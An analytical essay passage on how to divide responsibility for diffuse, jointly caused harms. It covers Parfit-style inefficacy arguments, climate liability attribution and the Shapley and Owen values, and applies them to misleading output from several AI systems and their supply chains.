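Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the appeal to expected consequences, which Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Parfit also make. Much of the criticism is that real causal mechanisms are more complicated than the one in the chicken example. For instance, a shop that regularly throws away unsold meat might not order less after losing a few sales, so the chance that one customer changes anything could be much smaller than 1/N. The saturating function is an extreme case of this problem, because nothing further can be triggered once 4 units are in circulation.

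Other cases don't seem to have a trigger. In Parfit's example of the Harmless Torturers, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by too little to notice. After a thousand presses, the victims are in agony. Chappell argues, as Kagan does, that some of the presses must change how the pain feels, because if every stage felt exactly like the one before, the last stage would feel exactly like the first. Victims may miss the change because they have to compare their pain with an imprecise memory of it. On average, each press adds a thousandth of the agony for each of a thousand victims, which is equivalent to fully torturing one person.

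On this view, collective harm poses no special problem. Each torturer does a great deal of harm in expectation, and that harm is unusual only in being spread so thinly, so "I can't make a difference" is a bad excuse. Chappell likewise argues that a 0.002 percent chance of causing a million deaths is as bad, in expectation, as causing 20.

Julia Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan challenged his approach for cases where there is no precise fact about whether an outcome is harmful. Being badly informed might be such a case, since there may be no exact number of false pages at which a well-informed public becomes badly informed. But this doesn't obviously defeat Chappell's argument about averages, because each page could still make things slightly worse without a sharp boundary.

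*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) outlines another solution, which Nefsky first developed in 2017. She uses a version of Parfit's example in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will be driven to ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man about one extra drop, and he would feel the same without it. Nefsky suggests that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it doesn't change the outcome by itself, so adding a pint can make progress towards relieving the men's thirst. This applies only while the outcome is open. If a reliable machine will top up the cart whatever anyone does, adding a pint doesn't help.

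She is equally critical of philosophers who drop the requirement of influence and say that taking part is enough. On one such view, anyone who adds to the underlying quantity, such as water in the cart or carbon in the air, participates in what follows. In her counterexample, two hikers are starving beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has five dollars, another has ten and a third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them, and the quarter would not buy another. The third passer-by has no moral reason to put it in, even though it would add to the money in the machine. Similarly, if villains are flooding a canal to drown a man, a rescuer who jumps in raises the water level very slightly without joining the plot.

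The same distinction applies to C in the threshold case. If A and B are certain to emit 8 units, C's 2 units are like the quarter, and adding them isn't enough to make C responsible for the collapse in trust. If A or B might still cut back, the outcome is open and C's output may help to cause the collapse. Nefsky's account therefore gives firms a reason to act before the harm occurs. She treats why anyone should avoid being a cause of an inevitable harm as a separate question. Her account also doesn't provide a number for a court to use afterwards.

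Chappell's averaging is persuasive when nobody knows whether their contribution will come early, late or at a critical point, but the average can mislead people who do know. In the saturating case, 10 units of output cause 10 units of harm, an average of 1 per unit, but a manager at C with good data on A and B would know that C's 2 units add no harm. Parfit concedes this in the 1988 draft, where he accepts shares of the total only when average and marginal effects are the same.

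### One policy, millions of outputs

Most of this dispute is about people whose individual acts seem negligible, such as shoppers and drivers. An AI developer is in a different position, because one decision about how thoroughly to check a model's answers affects every answer the model gives. To see how much this matters, suppose each unit of output in the example represents a million misleading items, so A emits 5 million. The table compares two ways of working out the effect of these items.

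| Harm function | Remove each of A's items alone, then add up the effects | Remove all of A's items together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 5 |
| Accelerating | about 10 | 7.5 |
| Saturating | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold | 0 | 10 |

In the threshold case, A's policy determines whether the harm occurs, even though no single item makes any difference. Its developer can't use the shopper's excuse, because the developer never chose the items one by one. In the accelerating case, judging items separately overstates A's effect, because each item's effect is calculated with the other 9,999,999 still in place.

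The effect on each reader may still be tiny, so in the 1988 draft Parfit suggests imagining the same total harm concentrated on one person. He calls these matching cases Glover pairs, after the philosopher Jonathan Glover. If a false answer wastes one minute for each of a million people, the matching harm is taking nearly two years from one person's life. Parfit thinks the reasons against causing the two harms are equally strong, although someone willing to take two years from one identifiable person may show a worse character and deserve more blame.

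Looking at whole policies therefore removes much of the inefficacy problem for large developers, but it doesn't help with overdetermination. A's marginal contribution is still zero in the saturating case because of how much B and C emit, and C's is still zero in the threshold case. The inefficacy problem also remains in full for an individual user who reposts one false answer.

Marginal contribution always depends on which policies are compared, and few developers would choose between their present output and none. If A reduced its misleading output by 40 percent, from 5 units to 3, the total would fall to exactly 8 and the threshold harm would still occur. A could spend heavily on this reduction and prevent no harm, whereas a slightly larger one would prevent all of it. In the accelerating case, the 40 percent reduction would prevent 3.6 units of harm. "Marginal risk", a related measure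 that developers use in their safety frameworks, also depends on a baseline.

### Leaving out one oil company

Climate scientists have calculated marginal contributions to a real diffuse harm. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the economic damage from extreme heat attributable to each of 111 large fossil fuel producers. Many claimants must show that an injury would not have happened but for the defendant's actions, and the researchers wanted to meet that legal test.

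Their method compares the world as it was with a simulated world in which one company's emissions never happened. They took each company's emissions from Carbon Majors, a public database built partly from company filings, and included the carbon released when customers burned the company's fuel. The calculation then had three steps:

1. They ran a simplified climate model more than 1,000 times with the world's actual emissions, and again after subtracting one company's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference was that company's effect on global temperature.
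2. They used patterns from 80 simulations by more detailed climate models to translate this global difference into changes in the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. They used an estimated relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to calculate each region's lost income. They repeated this 10,000 times per region to allow for uncertainty, and assumed that economies recover from a hot year within two or three years.

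For 1991 to 2020, they estimate that heat caused by the 111 companies' emissions cost the world economy $28 trillion, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Saudi Aramco's emissions account for $2.05 trillion, with a range of $0.85 trillion to $3.64 trillion. Chevron's emissions very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses. These sums are large even though the physical effects are small. Chevron is responsible for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020. The average estimates for Exxon, Chevron and BP total $5.34 trillion, according to Axios' *New science on climate harms could boost litigation* (2025).

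Callahan and Mankin also considered dividing liability in proportion to emissions. They point out that the same emissions can do different amounts of damage at different times, so a company that emitted 2 percent of the carbon didn't necessarily cause 2 percent of a given loss. Some jurisdictions have limited a company's liability according to its market share.

Removing companies one at a time has the same weakness here as in the accelerating case. In this model, emissions make hot days hotter and, by raising average temperatures, also make each further degree of extreme heat more damaging. The damages calculated separately for many companies could therefore add up to more than the damage they caused together. The excess may be modest when each company caused only a small fraction of the warming, but a court that charged all 111 would need to check how large it was.

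The biggest assumption is that, in the simulated world without Chevron, all other emitters behave exactly as they did in reality. Callahan and Mankin also hold changes in the global oil trade constant, so no rival sells oil to Chevron's customers. In practice, rivals would presumably have sold them some, which means the estimates probably overstate how much better off the world would have been if Chevron had never existed. They are better understood as estimates of the damage done by the fuel that Chevron sold.

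The study has had little effect on compensation so far. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* (2025) explains that it covers only economic damage from extreme heat. It could help Multnomah County in Oregon, which is suing oil companies for $50 billion over a 2021 heatwave, but could not easily help the parts of North Carolina that Hurricane Helene flooded. When the study appeared, no climate case had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Atmos' *new study links 174 companies to deadly heat waves* reports that Callahan later said a successful damages case against a fossil fuel producer was still years away.

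Applying the method to AI also requires an assumption about how rivals would respond. If A disappeared, many of its users would turn to B and C. If B and C then replaced 3 of A's 5 units, total output would fall only to 8, and A's marginal contribution would drop from 5 to 2 in the linear case and from 10 to 0 in the threshold case. A regulator considering a ban on A should allow for this replacement, because it needs to know what the ban would achieve. A court dividing up past damage has good reason to hold the rivals' output fixed. Otherwise each firm could reduce its liability by arguing that its competitors would have done the same damage, which is the excuse that Thompson rejected.

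## How does the Shapley value divide a shared harm?

Marginal contributions add up to the total harm only in the linear case, so a court dividing 10 units of past damage needs another rule. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known candidate in 1953 as a way to split proceeds among people who earn more together than apart, and the same arithmetic can split a loss.

Suppose A, B and C enter the market one at a time, and each firm pays for the harm its system adds on arrival. In the saturating case, A's firm would pay for all 10 units of harm if A came first and for none if A came last. The *Shapley value* removes this dependence on order by averaging each contributor's added harm over every possible order of arrival, of which there are six for three systems.

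| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4.58 | 3.33 | 2.08 |

In the third row, B arrives first and its 3 units of output cause 7.5 units of harm. A then adds 5 units, but only the first causes more harm, because harm stops growing once total output reaches 4 units. C arrives last and adds no harm. Every row adds up to 10, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

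Listing orders soon becomes tedious, so the usual formula groups together all the orders in which the same contributors arrive before *i*:

share of *i* = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ H(S and *i*) − H(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, and the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out *i*, including the empty one. A *coalition* is any subset of the contributors, considered as if only they were active. Its members need not have agreed on anything. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*, and the second is the harm that *i* adds to the coalition. For A and the coalition containing only B, the first bracket is 1! × 1! ÷ 3! (3! means 3 × 2 × 1), or one-sixth, because B alone precedes A in one of the six orders.

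The four harm functions give these shares:

| Harm function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Accelerating | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Saturating | 4.58 | 3.33 | 2.08 |
| Threshold | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the accelerating case, A, B and C would cause 2.5, 0.9 and 0.4 units of harm if each acted alone, or 3.8 in all. The other 6.2 units arise because each system's output makes the others' more damaging: 3 units come from A and B together, 2 from A and C, and 1.2 from B and C. Marginal contribution assigns each of these joint amounts in full to both systems involved. The averaging in the Shapley value splits each amount equally between them, so A's share is 2.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 5. The exact match with A's output results from the squaring. If harm grew with the cube of output instead (H = q³/100), the shares would be 4.70, 3.12 and 2.18.

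### What the axioms mean for blame

The main argument for averaging over orders is a theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying four conditions, called axioms.

*Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the total harm. Some philosophers would reject this requirement. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, mention David Cooper's comparison of a group's wrongdoing to a stew. The flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, and no ingredient has its own percentage of it. If the public's loss of trust is like the stew, the division into 5, 5 and 0 may be a convenient way to decide who pays how much, but it doesn't correspond to any real division of the harm.

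*Symmetry* means that two contributors get equal shares if they would add the same harm to every coalition that includes neither of them. In the threshold case, A and B each get a share of 5, although A emits more, because neither could bring output to 8 units without the other. Symmetry also means that a Shapley share reflects only a contributor's causal effect on the harm, so a careful firm gets the same share as a reckless one with the same output.

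The *null player* axiom assigns no share of the harm to a contributor that adds nothing to any coalition. C is a null player in the threshold case but not in the saturating case, where it adds nothing to the harm done by A and B together but would have caused 5 units of harm alone. The fact that the harm would have happened anyway therefore excuses a contributor only if that contributor would have made no difference to any coalition.

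*Additivity* means that a contributor's shares of two separate harms add up to its share of the combined harm. A regulator could assess the damage to medical information and to election news separately and add the two bills. Additivity also helps when the harm function is uncertain, because a firm's share of the expected harm is the average of its shares under each possibility. If trust is equally likely to collapse at any point between 6 and 10 units, the firms' expected marginal contributions add up to 22.5, but their Shapley shares of 4.58, 3.33 and 2.08 add up to about 10.

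Additivity is convenient, but less obviously a matter of fairness than the other three axioms. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that it is unnecessary. As Friedenberg and Halpern explain, he replaced additivity and the null player axiom with *strong monotonicity*, under which a contributor that adds at least as much to every coalition in one situation as in another must get at least as large a share in the first. Only the Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

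### Small changes in the harm function

These axioms don't help determine the harm function, and the shares can be very sensitive to it. Suppose that trust collapses at 9 units of output instead of 8. A and B together emit only 8, so the collapse now requires all three systems, and each system's share is 3.33. Although no firm has changed its conduct, C's share has risen from zero to the same as that of A, which emits two and a half times as much.

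A threshold of 7 divides the harm very differently. A can reach it with either of the others, but B and C can't reach it without A, so A's share is 6.67 and the other two have 1.67 each. It seems unlikely that anyone will soon know, to within a unit in ten, how much misleading text it takes to destroy trust in public information. Firms with a great deal of money at stake would be among those arguing about where the threshold lies.

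The linear and accelerating cases give the same shares, but someone would have to rule out a threshold before relying on that result.

### Splitting one system into several

The choice of how many systems to count also affects the shares. Suppose A's owner sells the same model as two products that emit 2.5 units each. In the threshold case, reaching 8 units now takes both products and B, so each of the three is assigned 3.33. The total share of A's owner rises from 5 to 6.67, while B's share falls from 5 to 3.33 although B has changed nothing. The table gives the owner's total for different numbers of equal products.

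| Harm function | One product | Two products | Five products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accelerating | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Saturating | 4.58 | 5 | 5.12 |
| Threshold | 5 | 6.67 | 4.05 |

In the threshold case, splitting A into five lowers the owner's bill, as it does under marginal contribution, but splitting A in two raises it. If the threshold were 7 units, splitting A in two would instead lower the bill from 6.67 to 5. A firm that doesn't know the threshold couldn't be sure whether a split would raise or lower its bill. A regulator could stop splits from changing the bill by counting all of one owner's products as a single contributor, though this would also change what the other firms pay.

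One could also treat each of the 10 units of output as a separate contributor. All 10 would be interchangeable, so symmetry would give them equal shares, and efficiency would make each share 1 unit of harm. A's share would then be 5, B's 3 and C's 2 under all four harm functions, including the threshold function. Dividing harm in proportion to output is therefore also a Shapley division, but among units of output instead of systems.

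Treating each unit as a separate contributor makes the harm function irrelevant, which is a considerable advantage when nobody knows it. But it ignores that one policy produced all 5 of A's units. Treating A as a single contributor accounts for this, though A's share then depends on a function that someone has to guess.

### From shares of harm to shares of blame

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide blameworthiness instead of harm. They start from Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition of blameworthiness for one person acting alone. A person is more blameworthy the more they believed their action raised the chance of the bad outcome compared with an alternative, and less blameworthy the more the alternative would have required them to sacrifice. For example, a person gets little blame for not preventing an accident if preventing it would have killed them.

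The definition fails for groups. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman overfishes because he expects at least 10 others to. Each is right that his own restraint would have changed almost nothing, so his blameworthiness is close to zero, even though the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

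The solution has two steps. The first gives every possible group a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1, based on how much its members could have reduced the chance of the outcome by coordinating and how burdensome that would have been. The fishermen, for example, might have lobbied for a legal cap on catches or installed sensors. If no two of them spoke the same language, coordination would have been so difficult that the group deserves little blame. The second step uses the Shapley formula to divide the whole group's blameworthiness among its members, with each possible group's blameworthiness in place of H.

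In one worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone thinks it should pass, but some members would benefit from voting no if it passes anyway. Five vote no, and it fails. Before the vote, one of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also believed that n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. Given those beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and hers is 0.073.

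If changing her vote would have cost only 500, her share rises to 0.120. If social pressure adds 3 points per member instead of 5, the committee's blameworthiness falls to 0.317, but hers rises slightly to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when persuasion is weak. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022, since she could have put pressure on the others.

The same method works for the saturating case. Suppose the three firms could have agreed, at no cost, to withdraw any of their systems, and the bad outcome is that harm reaches its maximum of 10. Only a group containing A and at least one other firm could have prevented this, so A gets two-thirds of the blame, and B and C get one-sixth each. The blame is divided much less evenly than the harm itself, of which A's share is 46 percent, because blame depends on each firm's power to prevent the outcome.

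But if competitors had no practical way to agree on how much to publish, their blameworthiness as a group would be low, and each firm's share would be lower still. Nobody would then be to blame for most of the harm. That may be the right verdict on the firms, but it doesn't solve the problem of many hands. A court would also have to decide whose beliefs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern allow it to use the beliefs that a firm ought to have held, so a developer that never measured its error rate couldn't use its ignorance as an excuse.

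Shapley shares have some support in law. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied them in 2016 to cases in which the damage each defendant did depended on what earlier defendants had done. The results seemed to agree with some existing case law and legal writing. Where the law lets a victim recover full damages from any one defendant, the shares could still determine how much that defendant recovers from the others.

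Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use a different baseline. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. For each coalition, Mu and Najib assume that the cars in it do what they really did and that any other car does whatever makes a crash least likely, rather than imagining the junction with a car missing.

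| Who fails to brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither car | 0.12 |
| Only car 1 | 0.6 |
| Only car 2 | 0.2 |
| Both cars | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives car 1 a share of 0.64 and car 2 a share of 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars braked, and nobody is responsible for that part. An AI regulator could similarly set aside the errors that remain after every reasonable precaution.

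Car 1 gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. That seems fair if the road made it harder for car 2 to stop, but not if car 2's owner neglected the tyres. With tyres as good as car 1's, car 2's share would have been 0.48, so the neglect halves its responsibility. A developer that never built any way to correct its model's errors would also get a smaller share, unless the regulator calculated that share as if the developer had built the controls it should have.

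Mu and Najib also claim that an agent's responsibility never falls when the bad outcome becomes broader. They assume in their proof that if every coalition does more harm, every share rises, which is not generally true. In the running example, if the threshold is lowered from 7 to 3 units, no coalition does less harm and some do more. Yet A's share falls from 6.67 to 5, because B can now cause the collapse alone.

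### When better conduct brings more blame

How past harm is divided also affects future conduct, since firms will expect the same rule next time. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) test several rules for this effect in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They study agents that share a goal, and divide blame among the agents for the gap between the best result they could have achieved and their actual result.

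A rule is *performance-monotonic* if an agent never receives more blame for switching to conduct that gives equal or better results while the other agents' conduct stays the same. No rule can have this property and also satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom.

In the threshold case, when A emits 5 units, A and B are interchangeable and C is a null player, so the three axioms together set A's share at 5. If A emits 4 units, the total is 9 and the collapse still occurs, but it now takes all three systems, so the axioms set A's share at 3.33. The harm is the same in both cases, so a performance-monotonic rule would have to assign A the same share.

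The failure is rather welcome in this example, because A pays less for emitting less. But it can also make a developer pay more for reducing harm. Suppose a chatbot and a search tool would each do 2 units of harm alone but do 10 together. Each system's share is 5. The chatbot's developer then redesigns it to take its facts from the search tool. This reduces the total harm to 9, but the redesigned chatbot would do 8 units of harm without the search tool. Its Shapley share is now the average of 8 and 9 − 2, or 7.5, so its developer pays 50% more.

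Triantafyllou and colleagues found this kind of failure in a simulation. One agent steers across a grid with dangerous squares. A second agent predicts what the first will do and can override it, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent performs best when its predictions are accurate, so it ought to receive the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution gives this result, but the Shapley value does not. The failure can't affect a firm in the running example that only cuts its output, because a smaller output never adds more harm to any coalition. It becomes a risk when systems depend on one another, as real AI products often do.

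Triantafyllou and colleagues also examine the *Banzhaf index*, which John Banzhaf developed to measure voting power. It uses the same added harms as the Shapley value but gives every coalition equal weight, 1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the shares need not add up to the total. With a threshold of 7, the index gives 7.5 to A and 2.5 each to B and C, a total of 12.5 units of blame for 10 units of harm. With a threshold of 9, it gives 2.5 to each and leaves a quarter of the harm unassigned. They call a rule *valid* if it never distributes more blame than there is to distribute, so the Banzhaf index isn't valid.

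Their second simulation tests this with four agents who all make the wrong choice. Success requires at least m of them to choose correctly. If m is 2, the Banzhaf formula gives each agent three-eighths of the blame, so the four shares add up to one and a half times the total. Marginal contribution gives each agent all of the blame if m is 1 and none if m is 2. Only the Shapley value gives shares that always add up to the total blame.

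Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise rule that never over-blames and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. But the rule distributes less blame the more coordination success requires. When success requires all four agents, it assigns only one-fifteenth of the total. This would make it a poor fit for diffuse harms, which often require many contributors. They conclude that no single rule is best.

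They add a principle for uncertain facts, based on the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An agent should never receive more blame just because investigators don't know exactly what the agents did. If a court extended this principle to cases where the threshold could be either 8 or 9 units, it would charge each firm the smaller of its two possible shares. A and B would each pay 3.33 and C would pay nothing, leaving a third of the damage unpaid.

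### Banks and simulated societies

Financial economists have used the Shapley value for a similar problem. A banking crisis harms people who have no connection with any particular bank, and several banks may contribute to it even if none could cause it alone. In 2010, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed starting with a measure of risk for the whole banking system, such as the expected loss in its worst outcomes. They calculate the same measure for every subset of banks, and each bank's share is the average amount it adds. That share depends on the bank's size, its own risk and its exposure to shocks that hit other banks. In their examples, the share grows more than proportionally with size, which is an argument for stricter capital requirements for the largest banks. Bank supervisors can work from balance sheets and measure losses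 in money, but nothing comparable exists for public information.

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to AI systems harming a shared environment. They simulated an economy, a financial market and a social network with language models as the inhabitants, and looked for the actions that led to a crisis. The economy and the market had 10 agents each and the social network had 20. Runs lasted between 20 and 34 steps on average. In the social network, agents liked, disliked or ignored posts, and the risk was polarisation, measured by how widely the agents' beliefs varied. The five models included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are now well behind the best available. For each model and setting, they analysed five runs that ended in an extreme event.

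They treated every action as a separate contributor. To find out what would have happened without some of them, they replaced those actions with safe ones that experts had chosen, replayed the rest exactly, and let the simulation recalculate the consequences. They then added up the Shapley values of each agent's actions.

Tang and colleagues' conclusion that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events is too strong, especially for the social network, which is the setting most like public information. They base it on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when a single agent among many contributes everything. The coefficient averaged 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market, and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. A coefficient of 0.36 can arise when 64 percent of the agents contribute equally and the rest contribute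 nothing.

They also deleted the highest-scoring actions and reran the simulations. With GPT-4o mini, removing the top 10 actions reduced risk by 45 percent in the economy, 60 percent in the market and 40 percent in the social network. Removing the top 10 according to random scores reduced it by 8, 1 and 15 percent. Across all models and settings, the Shapley scores beat four other methods in 24 of 30 comparisons, but in only 6 of the 10 for the social network. With Qwen-Plus, deleting the top 10 actions reduced polarisation in the social network by just 9 percent.

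In the economy, deleting Qwen-Plus's three highest-scoring actions increased the risk by 32 percent. This can happen because a Shapley value averages over many combinations of actions, while a deletion tests only one. Parfit likewise warned that a contributor's share doesn't predict the effect of removing that contributor.

### The number of coalitions

A group of n systems has 2ⁿ possible coalitions, counting the empty one. That is 8 coalitions for three systems, more than a million for 20, and about 10³⁰ for 100. Tang and colleagues had hundreds of actions in each run, so they couldn't examine every coalition. Instead, they estimated each contributor's average from a random sample of cases. To check the accuracy of this method, they ran small versions of the economy and the market, with 4 agents and 5 steps, and calculated the exact values for all 20 actions. With 1,000 samples, the similarity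 between the estimated and exact scores was typically above 0.99, where 1 means the proportions are identical.

Sampling would probably make the arithmetic manageable for real AI systems too. It reduces the number of coalitions to examine, but someone still has to estimate the harm each sampled coalition would have done. Tang and colleagues could do this by rerunning their simulation, but nobody can rerun the web without A.

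### Coalitions that never existed

One objection is that C should not be held responsible for harm it would have done in a world that never existed. At most a few of the 8 coalitions in the example ever existed, and in the saturating case C's share comes entirely from the three orders in which it arrives before A or before B has filled the market.

Marginal contribution and the courts' "but for" test also require an imaginary world, but the Shapley value requires some that are harder to predict. A world without C is fairly easy to imagine, because most of it stays the same. If C had been the only system, many of A's and B's customers would presumably have used it instead, so C's output would not have stayed at 2 units. The more systems a coalition leaves out, the less anyone knows about how the rest would have behaved.

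A court could avoid considering most of the imaginary coalitions by using the order in which the systems actually arrived. If that order was A, B, C, A would pay for all the harm in the saturating case. In the accelerating case, A, B and C would pay 2.5, 3.9 and 3.6, so B and C would each pay more than A despite emitting less. Both results depend heavily on timing, which is a poor basis for dividing continuing harm. All three systems publish every day, so some of A's pages came after some of C's even though A was founded first.

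Changing the baseline makes the coalitions more realistic. Mu and Najib ask what would have happened if the others had done their best, and Tang and colleagues substitute safe actions, so neither has to imagine that an agent never existed. For AI firms, the equivalent would be to compare each system with a well-tested version of itself, which its firm could have built. However, someone has to decide what counts as well tested, and a lenient standard would leave less harm to divide.

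A defender of the Shapley value can also argue that the axioms justify it and that the orders of arrival are only a way to calculate it. Three flatmates can agree that the formula divides the heating bill fairly without believing that they arrived in all six possible orders. I think this is the best defence of the method as a rule for sharing costs, but the formula still needs a figure for the harm from each coalition. If those figures are guesses, the shares are guesses too, however good the axioms are.

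## How is a share split among model, developer, deployer, platform and user?

The calculations so far treat A as a single contributor, but several parties help produce A's misleading output and bring it to readers. One invented example is an article claiming that a common painkiller causes memory loss. A developer trained a language model on a large part of the web, including forums where people had repeated this rumour. A software company, the *deployer*, pays for access to the model and sells a copywriting tool that runs on it. A user with a health blog asks the tool for an alarming article about painkillers and posts the result on a social media platform without checking it. Early readers share the article, so the platform's recommendation algorithm shows it to another 200,000 people.

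Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe arrangements like this one. Several organisations each control part of the chain, typically with no one in overall control. Data flows between them, and together they produce a result that none of them necessarily planned. One real example they give is copywriting software that repackaged GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

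| Actor | What it controls | What it can know | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, testing, how the model responds when unsure | How often the model makes false statements in tests | Who is using the copywriting tool, and why |
| Deployer | Choice of model, the tool's instructions, filters and warnings | What its customers ask for | What the model learned from |
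| User | The request, any checking, the decision to post | Whether anyone checked the article | How likely the model was to be wrong |
| Platform | Who sees the article, and how prominently | How fast it is spreading | Which model wrote it, and in answer to what request |

The last column illustrates what Cobbe and colleagues call the *accountability horizon*, the point beyond which an actor cannot see the rest of the chain. Companies generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with. This limited view is a problem for laws that rely on risk assessment. To predict the painkiller article, someone would have to know both the model's weaknesses and the blogger's purposes, and often nobody does.

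Some of this ignorance is avoidable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. But it points out that some risks arise only when different companies' technologies interact. The model might answer a neutral question about painkillers correctly, and the tool's instruction to write vividly might do no damage with a better model. In that case, neither company would have found the problem by testing its own part.

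Real chains are often longer than this one. Even an AI system built in-house may rely on a complex supply chain, as Brown (2023) notes in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*. The chain may include cloud providers, data suppliers and low-paid workers who label the training data. Cobbe and colleagues don't hold every member responsible for the outcome, because some provide only supporting services that have no meaningful effect on it. The firm that rents servers to the deployer probably falls into this group. But a court would first have to find out who the members were, and the chain can change each time someone uses an application. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the empirical record of these relationships as relatively underdeveloped.

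### What people could do without the model

Suppose articles made this way do 9 units of harm, and the harm requires a model, a user and a platform. For now, "model" stands for the developer and deployer together. All three are necessary, so each has a Shapley share of 3 units.

Now suppose the user and platform could have done 3 units of harm without the model, because the blogger would have written a few alarming articles by hand. The user and platform split those 3 units equally. The other 6 units still require all three contributors, so each gets 2. The model's share is now 2, and the user and platform have 3.5 each.

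The model's share has fallen by a third, although the total harm is still 9 units and the model behaves the same way. Less of the harm depends on the model when people could do more of it anyway.

| Harm possible without the model | Model | User | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

This seems right in principle. People spread health scares long before chatbots existed, and a developer shouldn't be held responsible for rumours that would have circulated without its product. In practice, the developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much the blogger could have written alone, and nobody can observe the true amount. The share also understates the effect of removing the model, which in the second row would prevent 6 units of harm, three times the model's share.

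The developer's share also depends on what the blogger would have used instead. If a rival's model would have done just as well, and a court treats that model as part of the background, the user and platform could have caused all 9 units of harm without the first model. The developer's share is then zero, and by the same argument so is every other developer's. A court could avoid this by asking what people could have done without any AI model, and then dividing the AI companies' combined share among them.

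Cobbe and colleagues suggest that parts of a supply chain may be less urgent to regulate if someone could swap them without affecting the outcome. This is sensible for a server company, but applying it to models would be a mistake, because several equally unreliable models could be interchangeable without being any less harmful.

### Dividing between chains, then within them

If the developer and deployer count separately, and the harm requires both of them as well as the user and platform, each of the four gets 2.25 units. The AI companies' combined share rises from 3 units to 4.5 only because they count as two contributors instead of one.

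Counting A's developer and deployer separately also changes competitors' shares, as it did when A's owner split its model into two products. In the threshold case, if A's output requires both the developer and the deployer, B's share again falls from 5 to 3.33.

The mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a solution in 1977. The *Owen value* first treats each group, here each supply chain, as a single contributor and calculates its Shapley share. It then divides that share among the chain's members. In effect, it averages only over orders in which no outsider arrives between members of the same chain. The table compares the results.

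| Harm function and method | A's developer | A's deployer | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, Shapley value | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Threshold, Owen value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Saturating, Shapley value | 1.46 | 1.46 | 4.38 | 2.71 |
| Saturating, Owen value | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.33 | 2.08 |

Under the Shapley value, adding a company to A's chain raises the chain's total share in the threshold case and lowers it in the saturating case. Under the Owen value, the number of companies in A's chain doesn't affect the shares of B and C.

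The second stage can produce unequal shares, because they depend on what some members of a chain could do without the others. Suppose A's chain consists of a model, its users and a platform, and the users and platform could emit 2 of A's 5 units without the model. In the linear case, the model's share is 1, and the users and platform have 2 each. In the threshold case, losing the model would reduce the three chains' total output to 7 units, which isn't enough to cause any harm. The model is then as necessary as the users and the platform, so each of the three has a share of 1.67.

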